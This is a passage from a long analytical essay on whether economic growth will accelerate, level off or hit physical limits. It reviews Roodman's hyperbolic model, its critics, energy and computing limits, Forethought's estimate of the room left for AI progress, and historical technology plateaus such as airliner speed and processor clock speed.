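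Output can accelerate for a similar reason. In his essay, Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which makes one unit of output. Each generation adds to each input an amount equal to its output. If technology stays fixed, output grows exponentially: 1, 2, 4, 8. If technology grows too, it multiplies what the other inputs yield, and output goes 1, 4, 36, 1,764.

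Standard growth models avoid this explosion because, following the economist Robert Solow, they assume that technology improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Their steady growth follows from that assumption, so Roodman thinks theory explains the acceleration of the past 10,000 years more easily than the steadiness of the past 200.

### Growth in a few separate steps

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes the same history without hyperbolic growth. He fitted world output over two million years with a sum of four exponentials, each with a constant growth rate, and an average error under 2%.

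An economy's growth can accelerate suddenly enough to look like a revolution to a historian, even if each part of the economy grows at a constant rate. Suppose that one part starts at 1,000 and doubles every 1,000 years, while another starts at 1 and doubles every 50 years. For centuries the second part is too small to notice, and the total grows at about 0.07% a year. After about 525 years the two parts are equal, and soon afterwards the total is growing at nearly 1.4% a year.

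Hanson identifies three main modes of economic growth (hunting, farming and industry) and finds that output grew about a hundred times faster in each than in the one before. If that pattern continued, a fourth mode would double world output within days, and he thought it might appear within the next century. He called the evidence weak. The pattern rests on only two transitions, and the close fit is less impressive than it looks because the output series came from the economist Brad DeLong, who filled in the early values with a formula. DeLong assumed that the relation between income and population growth from roughly 1850 to 1950 also held in the distant past. According to Roodman, the formula gives a substantial rise in income per head between AD 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison's later estimates show a slight fall.

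### Roodman's projection of infinite output in 2047

Roodman wanted to know whether the farming and industrial revolutions were real breaks or only random variation around one accelerating trend. His model can be written informally as

(dy/dt)/y = sy^B + δ + random shock

where y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ is the rate at which capital and knowledge wear out or get lost. The shocks stand for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and each one changes everything after it. For example, an early invention of the wheel would bring every later invention forward too.

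With data from 10,000 BC to 2019, his preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. If wear and shocks are small, each doubling of output then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take only a little over three times as long as the first. Any B above 0 implies that output becomes infinite at a finite date, and a larger B makes that date earlier.

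Roodman then ran the model forward 10,000 times from 2019 output. The median path becomes infinite in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69, though this does not include the chance that the model is wrong. The median date is fairly robust to errors in the ancient data. It moves only to 2050 if he shrinks the early figures by the margins above, and to 2043 if he inflates them. But it moves to 2175 if he uses population instead of output.

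The recent data matter much more. When Roodman stops the same series in 2000, the median projected date of the explosion is 2031. Adding the data through 2019 moves it back 16 years, to 2047. The explosion was therefore projected to be 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019. Either the date is an artefact of when the projection is made, or the trend has already broken.

There is more direct evidence that the trend has broken. Roodman's smooth curve towards 2047 passes close to actual output in 2019, but by then it is rising at about 6.4% a year, whereas real output took 19 years to double, an average of 3.7% a year. For 2024, the curve implies growth of nearly 8%, while the International Monetary Fund's estimate is about 3.3%.

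Roodman found the same weakness when he fitted the model only to the data before a given date and compared its forecast with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, so the industrial take-off was faster than the earlier trend implied. All four values since 1990 were low compared with the forecasts. If the shocks were random, the misses would not cluster in this way. Roodman accepts that the 19th century broke with the past and that his model leaves a lot out.

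David Roodman doesn't expect the infinite output that his model in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* projects. He thinks infinity in a model is a sign that something it ignores has become important. For instance, new inventions take time to spread, and production uses up energy and natural resources. When he adds resources that growth depletes, the simulated economy takes off and then collapses almost at once. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could grow explosively, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. One reader commented that even this was too much to conclude from the projection. The reader wrote that Kremer's population model also fitted the past until it stopped working, and that this seems to be what naturally happens to models of early growth.

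### Can the early data tell a curve from a staircase?

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), by Ben Garfinkel, is the most detailed criticism of the hyperbolic view. Garfinkel agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well. He says that most of the premodern data are extremely unreliable, and that Kremer's figures for all of 10,000 to 400 BC trace back to a single source.

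Even if we take the figures at face value, the acceleration is hard to find before the modern period. Garfinkel estimated Kremer's exponent B from population data that start in 10,000 BC, adding later dates one at a time. In the discussion under his post, he reports that the plausible range using data up to 1700 is about −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes 0, which means plain exponential growth, and excludes Kremer's value of 1. The estimate doesn't rise clearly above 0 until about 1750.

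Guinnane (2023) questions every statistical result that relies on McEvedy and Jones's population estimates. McEvedy and Jones rounded their numbers by fixed rules, so the errors aren't random and may not average out.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel was mostly testing the wrong claim. Whether B is 1 doesn't matter, because growth explodes for any B above 0, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55. This is a fair answer to the rejection of Kremer's value, and Garfinkel accepted it. But Garfinkel's range for B up to 1700 includes 0, so the reply doesn't resolve his doubt about the older trend.

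The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a different reply, which requires no regression. Suppose output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and no plausible error in the data is that large. Growth must therefore have sped up at some point between the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

This argument is weaker than it looks because it depends heavily on the figure for AD 1. Christiano himself notes that if output only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase before AD 1, which is much easier to believe. Kremer's series allows a similar check, with 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. If the AD 1 figure were 231 million, population would have grown by an average of 0.04% a year in both periods. That is 36% higher than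 Kremer's figure, but well within a 75% margin of error and close to Maddison's estimate of about 230 million.

Garfinkel also has reasons for preferring steps other than the population totals. Foragers couldn't accumulate much capital because they moved around. Farmers could, but they depended on muscle, wind and firewood for energy, and hardly any of them did organised research. He finds it easy to believe that each way of life had its own typical growth rate. Christiano objects that if seven different things raised growth, the total should rise gradually unless something made them all change together. In response, Garfinkel cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who links several of the changes in a causal chain. In Allen's account, trade made English wages high while coal was cheap, so inventing labour-saving machines was profitable, and growth then led to more growth.

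Roodman now thinks that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that all of them are over. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* still describes the data as a reasonable, though ambiguous, fit with a long acceleration. If growth followed a hyperbolic curve, the Industrial Revolution was one stretch of a trend that becomes most dramatic in this century, but if growth rose in steps, the Industrial Revolution was itself the turning point and we are living in the period of growth it began. Hanson's model allows for another step, but the pattern of past steps gives little idea of when it would come.

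### The slowdown since the 1960s

The evidence for slowing is much better than the evidence for early acceleration, because it comes from a period with censuses and national accounts. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and, as Roodman notes, had halved by the time he wrote. The number of people added each year peaked later, around 1990. The United Nations' 2024 projections show the total peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The same rise in population therefore has three possible turning points, spread over more than a century. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That date is now a few weeks away, and the population is about 8.3 billion.

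Earlier lulls in growth, such as the one in the first millennium, ended, and the current one could too. But it has a different cause. Famine and disease used to hold population down, whereas now people choose to have fewer children even as they get richer. Women had about five children each in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s. This decline breaks Kremer's loop, in which more output led to more people and more people led to more ideas.

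Income per head in the richest countries has grown by around 2% a year for about 150 years, and that rate has neither risen nor clearly fallen. Roodman gives an average of 1.7% for the United States since 1820, which doubles income every 41 years. World output has grown faster, partly because population was still rising and partly because countries such as China were catching up, and neither can go on forever.

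Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the loop between population and output explains the long acceleration, and that its breakdown explains the recent steady growth. His related post, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, assumes that new ideas get harder to find. A constant number of researchers then makes slower and slower progress, and growth stays exponential only if the population grows exponentially. While extra output still led to extra people, population could grow faster than exponentially, and so could output. Once that link broke, there was no reason to expect further acceleration. On this view, growth since 1880 is unsurprising and gives no reason to expect output to return to Roodman's curve unless something else, such as AI that does the work of people, restores the loop.

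In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon calls 1870 to 1970 the "special century" because electricity, the combustion engine, running water and modern medicine transformed ordinary life in the United States. Many of these gains could happen only once. Travel went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet and has hardly become faster since. After 1970, total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, grew only about a third as fast as it had between 1920 and 1970. Gordon's evidence concerns one country, and he may underrate inventions that save little labour but matter to people. In *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (2017), the economic historian Mokyr is sceptical of the recent revival of pessimistic forecasts, which he calls "doomster" forecasts.

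Andrey Korotayev, who studies growth in the world system, places the end of the global acceleration around 1970. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), he accepts that the lists of great evolutionary and historical events converge on a date in this century, but reads that date as an inflection point, after which change gradually slows. This part of his case has all the problems of milestone lists. It is also easy to produce more such dates. An interviewee in Technology Networks' *Have Technological Advances Peaked?* places one singularity in 2018, a new wave of acceleration from 2030 and another singularity in 2106. The slowdown in population growth since the 1960s is the stronger evidence for Korotayev's view, because it doesn't depend on any such list.

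If Gordon or Korotayev is right, the turning point is behind us. DeLong places it even earlier, in the long 19th century. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013), he agrees with Shalizi, a statistician, that the singularity happened then, and doubts that people will see such a profound change happen so quickly again.

### The last two centuries from other dates

If growth were exponential, an observer at any date would find that the growth rate over the previous 200 years equaled the average rate over all earlier time. We can use Kremer's series to check what people at various dates would have found if they had known its figures.

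| Observer's date | Growth per year in the last 200 years | Average growth per year from 10,000 BC until then | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD 400 | 0% | 0.038% | 0 |
| AD 600 | 0.026% | 0.037% | 0.7 |
| AD 1000 | 0.093% | 0.037% | 2.5 |
| AD 1200 | 0.153% | 0.038% | 4 |
| 1950 | 0.62% | 0.044% | 14 |

An observer in AD 400 would have thought growth was over. An observer in 1200 might have suspected an acceleration, though errors in the data could account for much of it. The ratio is 14 for 1950 and, on Roodman's figures, about 44 for world output in 2019. Doubling the population estimate for 10,000 BC would hardly change these ratios. The last two centuries therefore look unlike the millennia before them from any vantage point, including that of a historian in the year 3000.

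Population growth peaked in 1968, and income per head in the richest countries grows no faster than it did a century ago, so the present decade doesn't stand out in the long-run record. The record is also compatible with very different futures. Roodman projects explosive growth from it, Hanson a new mode of growth, and Korotayev a long deceleration. They disagree mainly about which part of the past to extrapolate from. Roodman writes that he doesn't know whether most of the history of technological advance is behind us or ahead.

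## How far physical law lets growth continue

Some futures that the long-run record allows eventually become physically impossible. Only a finite amount of matter and energy is within reach, and anything that doubles at regular intervals uses up a finite supply sooner than most people expect.

### Several world economies per atom

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, asks how long the world economy could keep growing at 2% a year, roughly the rate in the richest countries. After t years at that rate it has grown by a factor of 1.02^t. Taking logarithms gives

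log10(growth factor) = t × log10(1.02) = 0.0086t

For 8,200 years this comes to 70.5, so the economy would be 10^70.5, or about 3 × 10^70, times its present size.

Karnofsky compares this with the number of atoms in the galaxy. He takes a high estimate of the Milky Way's mass, 4.5 trillion Suns, and treats all of it as hydrogen, which gives 5.4 × 10^69 atoms. This overstates the count, because hydrogen atoms are the lightest. Nobody could bring in more atoms from outside the galaxy in time, because it extends about 129,000 light-years from its centre and nothing travels faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies as big as today's.

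The result depends much more on the growth rate than on the number of atoms. At 2% growth a year, a thousandfold error in the number of atoms moves the date by about 350 years, and ten billion extra galaxies would add only about 1,160 years. At 3% a year the economy outgrows 10^70 atoms in about 5,500 years, at 1% in 16,200 years, and at 0.1% in 161,000 years.

Growth by a factor of 10^70 takes about 233 doublings. Karnofsky points out that an economy doubling every year would therefore hit the limit within about 250 years, and one doubling every month within 20.

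He adapted the argument from Hanson, who assumed a doubling every 15 years. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes Hanson's result of growth by a factor of 10^200 in 10,000 years. Each atom in the galaxy would then have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living.

### Energy use and waste heat

The physicist Tom Murphy has made a similar calculation for energy, first on his blog, Do the Math, and later in a journal article. World energy use has typically grown by 2–3% a year over the past century. Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, assumes 2.3%, because that gives a convenient factor of ten per century. The time until energy use reaches a given limit is then

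years = 100 × log10(limit/present use)

The table applies this formula to the present use of 18 terawatts (TW), or 18 trillion watts.

| Limit | Power (TW) | Years until use reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Panels of 20% efficiency on all land | 7,000 | 260 |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 174,000 | 400 |
| The Sun's entire output | 3.8 × 10^14 | 1,330 |
| 100 billion stars like the Sun | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2,430 |

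The last row is impossible for another reason, since even light needs about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

A new source of energy such as fusion would not help for long, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Murphy estimates the surface temperature, in kelvin, as

T = [(F(1 − α) + p0 exp(rt))/4σ]^(1/4) + 33

Here F is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre), α is the share that Earth reflects (0.293), and σ is the constant that relates temperature to radiation. The heat from human energy use is p0, which was about 0.1 on the same scale as F in the year 2000, and r is its growth rate. The final 33 degrees are a rough allowance for greenhouse gases. With no growth, the formula gives 288 K, or 15°C, which is close to Earth's actual average surface temperature. With growth of 2.3% a year, the surface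 would reach the boiling point of water after about 430 years.

Earth would become uninhabitable earlier than that. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) draws on detailed climate models in which 10–21% more heating than the Sun now provides sets off a runaway greenhouse effect. Growth of 2.3% a year would add that much heat in about 300 years.

Murphy doesn't offer any of this as a prediction. He says that growth in energy use has already been weakening for 50 years, and that few people expect the population to keep growing for centuries. What he wants to show is that growth in energy use on Earth will be short compared with the life of civilisation. That conclusion seems safe, but the dates are not. Abbot and Malani break down the growth of energy use between 1965 and 2020 as follows:

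energy (2.07%) = population (1.54%) + income per head (1.73%) − efficiency (1.2%)

Efficiency here means dollars of output per unit of energy. If population stops growing while income per head and efficiency keep growing at the same rates, energy use grows by only 0.53% a year. In that case, Abbot and Malani put the heat limit 1,500 to 2,000 years away, though their own formula gives about 1,300 to 1,400. If growth in income per head also slows to 1.2%, energy use stops rising and never reaches the limit.

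This last case needs efficiency to improve forever. After a thousand years of improvement at 1.2% a year, a dollar of output would take about 1/150,000 as much energy as it does now. Machines can't provide gains that large. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80–90% efficient and that LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light. Most of the gain would have to come from people spending money on things that need little energy.

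Abbot and Malani also try a model in which the pace of innovation depends on the number of workers and on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With a small change in the second factor, the economy goes from reaching the heat limit in under 200 years to never reaching it. I would not put much weight on the early dates, because the model holds output growth fixed and makes energy cover any shortfall in innovation. Energy accounts for only about 2% of output, so raising output by 1% through energy alone takes about 65% more energy. In practice, an economy short of new ideas would slow down long before it reached the heat limit. The limit also disappears if people move power generation or heavy industry into space, because the heat is no longer released on Earth.

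### Growth in value without more matter

A limit on atoms or energy doesn't obviously limit the economy. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2009) objected to Hanson's argument on the grounds that "economics is about value, not matter". He saw no reason why growth couldn't continue forever in simulations if people accept vivid virtual goods in place of real ones. In a second Econlib post (2009), he imagined a universe with just one person and a very good virtual-reality machine, inside which that person is a god.

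Karnofsky takes up this objection in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He agrees that an economy could in principle produce more than today's world output for every atom it contains. Suppose someone invents an experience for which the market will pay $10^85. A single sale would make the economy about 10^71 times as large as today's, and the buyer's body contains only about 10^28 atoms. But he argues that someone who valued the experience that highly, valued their own life at no more than a year of world output, and was neutral about risk would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. If one person for each atom in the galaxy took the gamble, they would probably all die without anyone winning.

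Karnofsky then tries to be as generous as possible. He supposes that the best second of your life was worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy was a person having a whole year of such seconds. He calculates that 2% growth would reach this total in 9,150 years. (He uses 3 × 10^8 seconds for a year, which is ten times too many, but correcting this brings the date forward by only about 116 years.) If growth continued for another 1,200 years, each atom's year would have to be some 20 billion times better.

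Karnofsky asks why anyone would expect a trend only a couple of centuries old to last for 10,000 years, though he says he hasn't proved that it can't. He also thinks that people who understood value well enough to create such experiences would quickly arrange matter in the best possible way, rather than improve it by 2% a year for millennia.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects steady growth for 10,000 years, but it rests on intuitions about how good an experience can be. Physics provides no figure for the most value an atom can support. Many physicists think that a finite region with finite energy can be in only finitely many distinguishable states. If so, and if each state has a finite value, there is a maximum, but the argument doesn't establish how high it is. Karnofsky also assumes that 2% growth means 2% more of whatever people value. Official statistics measure something narrower,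 by comparing quantities at market prices, and nobody has had to make such comparisons across thousands of years of new products.

Murphy has a different argument against endless growth in value. He imagines that half of the economy depends on physical resources and stops growing, while the economy as a whole keeps growing tenfold per century. The physical part's share of the economy would then fall to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy would become almost free, which he finds absurd because one person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price. He concludes that the rest of the economy would have to stop growing too.

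I don't think a resource in fixed supply must either become free or stop economic growth. Economists measure real growth by holding prices constant, but actual prices can change. If something is scarce and people still want it, its price rises relative to other things, and it can keep its share of spending while the rest of the economy grows. The supply of land has hardly changed in two centuries, yet land still isn't free and the economy has kept growing.

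Physical limits therefore constrain energy use, the tonnage of materials and the number of human bodies most firmly. None of these can grow at recent rates for more than a few thousand years, and on Earth the limit is probably a few centuries away. Physical limits constrain economic output only if there is a limit to how much people can value a given amount of matter and energy. There probably is one, but counting atoms doesn't prove it. The calculations give only the latest date by which growth must slow, and cost, regulation or demand may slow it much earlier.

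### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Caplan's virtual worlds would run on computers, and computers need energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln(2)

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, a warm room, this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, is therefore enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

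The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Erasing a bit that could be 0 or 1 leaves it with only one possible state, which lowers its disorder. Total disorder can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much disorder as the bit loses, and they gain it as heat. Ordinary chips erase bits all the time. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) says the gate "forgets" which pair it had.

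Real chips use far more energy than this minimum. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule at 16-bit precision, where an operation (FLOP) is one basic step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a central estimate of about 200 times that figure for the maximum efficiency of CMOS, the standard kind of chip, with a typical error of a factor of five in either direction.

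Even that maximum, a 200-fold improvement, is well short of Landauer's limit. To hold a bit reliably, a transistor needs 10 to 100 times the minimum energy. Each operation also switches at least 30 transistors, perhaps 3,000, and the chip has to charge the wires between them. Efficiency has recently doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, chips would reach the maximum in about 21 years.

Reversible computing could go beyond Landauer's limit without breaking any law of physics, because the limit applies only to erasure. For example, one reversible gate has two inputs, A and B, and leaves A alone but flips B whenever A is 1. Applying the gate a second time restores the original inputs, so it has erased nothing. An AND gate can be reversible too if it keeps both inputs and stores the answer in a third bit. A reversible computer accumulates intermediate results, but it can copy out the final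 answer and then run the steps backwards to clear the rest.

The energy lost per step can then, in principle, be as small as we like. But the circuits have to change state slowly to avoid losing energy, they need more memory, and correcting errors still erases bits. Ho and colleagues leave reversible designs out of their estimate because chips would need a substantial redesign to use them. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* notes that some ideas from reversible computing already save energy in today's chips.

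### Forethought's estimate of the room left for AI

The research group Forethought applied these limits to AI in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) to find out how far an intelligence explosion could go. An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing improvement of AI once AI systems do the research that improves AI. The paper measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Because the two factors multiply, their orders of magnitude (factors of ten) add. One order of magnitude is about 3.3 doublings.

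| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 40 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 20 |
| Chip production, with energy captured on Earth | 5 | 17 |
| Chip production, with all the Sun's energy | 14 | 47 |
| Total, with energy captured on Earth | 23 | 76 |
| Total, with all the Sun's energy | 32 | 106 |

Forethought published this as a rough research note and warned that it had less confidence in the methods and conclusions. The three estimates differ a lot in quality.

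Of the estimated gains available on Earth, the one from software is the largest and has the least to do with physics. Forethought assumes that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP of computing in the brain. It also assumes that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10^29 FLOP, based on the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 matching the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of GPT-6's computations is as useful as one of a person's, the brain learns 10^5 times more efficiently, so software has at least 5 orders of magnitude left to gain. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 because the brain is not the best possible learner, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution searches blindly. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, and Forethought uses the midpoint, 12.

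The range of 4 to 10 is the weakest step in the calculation. It comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one of them said they interviewed people about how much efficiency could improve beyond the brain, then had reviewers check the results. He called the estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that the range should be wider. Even the published range covers a factor of a million, as much as the entire estimate for chip technology. No known law sets the minimum computing needed to learn a skill.

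Forethought takes the 200-fold improvement from Ho and colleagues as the limit for present chip designs, then calculates what Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, would allow. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result erases at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, a chip could perform 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13, which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement.

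The figure of 10 erasures is optimistic for an ordinary chip, because each gate inside the multiplier can also erase a bit. Ho and colleagues describe a 4-bit multiplier with 28 gates and adders. If the number grows with the square of the precision, as they assume, an 8-bit multiplier has about 112, so 100 erasures would be a better guess than 10. Reliable storage also takes 10 to 100 times the minimum energy. These two corrections cut the estimate from 6.5 orders of magnitude to about 4. To get all 6.5, a chip would have to do most of its arithmetic reversibly, and Landauer's limit would then no longer be a firm ceiling.

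Forethought bases its estimate for chip production on the energy available to run the chips. AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could multiply the economy's energy supply by about 3,000. Together these give a factor of 300,000, which Forethought rounds down to 5 orders of magnitude. If the factor of 3,000 applies to all energy use, the supply would reach 54,000 TW, almost eight times what Murphy calculates for covering all land with 20%-efficient solar panels. The factor is more plausible if it applies only to electricity, because the world uses much less electricity than total energy.

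Capturing all of the Sun's light would add 9 more orders of magnitude, since Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of it. The physics of this step is the best understood in the estimate, but the engineering is the furthest from what we can do now. Murphy calculates that a shell around the Sun at Earth's distance would take as much material as the entire Earth contains, even if it were only 4 millimetres thick.

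The total of 23 orders of magnitude could easily be wrong by several in either direction. It also has no single starting date, because the software estimate starts from GPT-6 and the chip estimates from the hardware of 2025. Still, effective compute would have to double dozens of times before it reached any of these ceilings. At one doubling a year, 76 doublings would take 76 years and 106 would take 106. At one a month, they would take a little over six years and just under nine. Forethought says progress could slow long before then, through diminishing returns or regulation.

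### Which limits new physics could move

Some of these limits could rise without new physics. The 200-fold limit applies to one family of chips, and engineers could switch to another. Reversible computing avoids Landauer's limit, and moving industry into space avoids the waste-heat limit. The software estimate is a guess about algorithms, and a better idea could prove it wrong.

People could get round the speed of light, the conservation of energy and the second law of thermodynamics only if current physics is wrong, or holds only under conditions that they could escape. Hanson makes this exception too. In a passage from his book *The Age of Em* that appears in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, he writes that growth must end "unless we greatly misunderstand the nature of physical law". He gives a growth factor of 10^3000 over a million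 more years, which needs growth of only about 0.7% a year.

People have misjudged limits before. Murphy notes that Adam Smith, Malthus, Ricardo and Mill all expected growth to be temporary because they considered land the ultimate resource, and that none of them foresaw the effect of fossil fuels. But fossil fuels added a resource without changing the laws of physics, and another new resource would only postpone the end of exponential growth. If a discovery multiplied the available matter and energy by a million, growth at 2% a year would use up the gain in about 700 years. To remove the limit, new physics would have to provide a supply that itself keeps growing exponentially, or let people get ever more value from the same supply.

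## Technologies that levelled off for practical reasons

Passenger jets cruise no faster today than they did around 1960, although it is physically possible to fly many times faster. Plateaus like this depend on what people want, what they can afford and what their governments allow, so they can end if those change.

### Why improvement stops early

A technology can level off because the next improvement costs more than people think it is worth. The cost tends to rise because engineers make the easy improvements first. LePoire observes in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* that fewer and fewer chip-making companies could stay at the frontier as the work became more complex and expensive. Demand can also run out while the cost stays the same. A quartz watch that drifts by a few seconds a week is good enough for nearly everyone, so hardly anyone will pay for one that is a thousand times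 more accurate. Safety rules and other regulations can add to the cost or close a market.

Extra money helps less when research is held up by slow experiments. A wheat breeder can hire more staff to test more varieties at once, but still has to wait for the harvest. A trial of a heart drug has to last until some of the patients have had heart attacks.

A rival technology can also make further work on an older one pointless. Engineers were still refining mechanical calculators in the 1960s, and within about ten years electronic ones had taken their market. Mechanical calculators have hardly improved since, but calculating has become vastly cheaper.

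### The cruising speed of passenger aircraft

| First airline service | Aircraft | Approximate cruising speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1936 | Douglas DC-3 | 300 |
| 1952 | de Havilland Comet | 740 |
| 1958 | Boeing 707 | 900 |
| 1970 | Boeing 747 | 900 |
| 1976 | Concorde | 2,150 |
| 2011 | Boeing 787 | 900 |

Between 1936 and 1958 the cruising speed of airliners tripled, or grew about 5% a year. Had that rate continued, they would now fly at roughly 27,000 km/h, almost fast enough to orbit the Earth. Astronauts have travelled at that speed since 1961, so no law of nature prevents it.

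The first obstacle is fuel. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, which is about 1,060 km/h at cruising height. In level flight the engines have to supply

thrust = weight/(lift-to-drag ratio)

The ratio of lift to drag was about 17 for the 747 and about 7 for Concorde at twice the speed of sound, so Concorde needed about 2.4 times as much thrust per tonne. Concorde had about 100 seats, and it burned roughly as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a 747 carrying four times as many passengers.

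Concorde cut the flight from London to New York from seven or eight hours to about three and a half, but too few people were willing to pay its very high fares. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the sonic boom, which limited Concorde mostly to ocean routes. The price of oil then rose about fourfold. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service. One crashed near Paris in 2000, killing 113 people, and British Airways and Air France retired the rest in 2003.

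Demand was weak even for a small gain in speed. In 2001 Boeing proposed the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown 15–20% faster than other airliners, just below the speed of sound. Airlines preferred lower fuel bills, so Boeing dropped it and built the 787, which flies at the usual speed and burns about 20% less fuel than the aircraft it replaced. Tanner Greer remarks on his blog, The Scholar's Stage, that computers have made it easier to buy a plane ticket while the plane travels slower. He is roughly right, since airlines often fly a little below an aircraft's top cruising speed to save fuel.

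This plateau has lasted for more than 60 years, but some of its causes could go away. In 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the American ban on supersonic flight over land, and NASA flew the X-59, a research aircraft shaped with the aim of softening the sonic boom to a thump. A supersonic airliner would still need more fuel per passenger than a subsonic one.

### Lamps and a ceiling that is close

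Luminous efficacy is the amount of visible light, in lumens, that a lamp gives for each watt of power. Edison's lamp of 1879 gave less than 2 lumens per watt. Tungsten filaments raised this to about 10 in the 1910s, but ordinary filament bulbs never got much beyond 15. A glowing filament gives off most of its energy as heat, and a filament hot enough to do much better would melt. Fluorescent tubes, on sale from 1938, eventually reached about 100. White LEDs started at around 5 in the 1990s and later overtook the tubes. The best household LED bulbs now give more than 200.

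Lamps improved more than a hundredfold in 140 years through three technologies, each of which took over when the one before had little room left to improve. They can't improve that much again. Murphy calculated in 2012 that a perfect source of white light would give between 250 and 370 lumens per watt, depending on how white the light has to look, so a bulb that already gives 200 lumens per watt can't even double its efficacy. The limit comes from the sensitivity of the human eye, so it would apply to any new type of lamp too.

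An observer in 1960 would have needed to know how aircraft and filament bulbs worked to tell why each had stopped improving. Aircraft were limited by costs and bulbs by the melting point of tungsten, but the curves alone could not have shown this difference.

### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second. One megahertz (MHz) is a million steps.

| Year | Intel processor | Clock speed (MHz) |
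|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 4004 | 0.74 |
| 1978 | 8086 | 5 |
| 1989 | 486 | 25 |
| 2000 | Pentium III | 1,000 |
| 2004 | Pentium 4 | 3,800 |
| 2024 | Core i9 | 6,200, in short bursts |

Processor clock speed doubled about every 2.7 years until 2004. At that pace, it would have reached about 670,000 MHz by 2024.

They didn't, because of heat. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly proportional to

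CV²f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. For decades, each new generation of chips shrank lengths and voltages to about 0.7 of what they had been, and ran about 1.4 times as fast. Power per transistor therefore fell to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. Since each transistor also took up half the area, a square millimetre of chip stayed as cool as before. In the early 2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With V fixed, the same shrinkage leaves power per transistor unchanged, and the heat from each square millimetre doubles. Hobbyists have run desktop chips above 9,000 MHz, but they needed liquid helium to cool them.

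Meanwhile the number of transistors kept rising. The Pentium 4 of 2004 had 125 million, and Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion, although its clock runs at less than 2,000 MHz. Engineers used the extra transistors to do many calculations side by side. How much this helps depends on the task. If a share p of the work can be divided among N processors and the rest has to happen in sequence, the work speeds up by a factor of

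1/((1 − p) + p/N)

a rule known as Amdahl's law. With p at 95%, even infinitely many processors make the task only 20 times faster. Graphics and neural networks divide very well, so people who used computers for them barely noticed the plateau. For someone whose program has to run one step after another, progress slowed sharply around 2004.

### Whether ideas get harder to find

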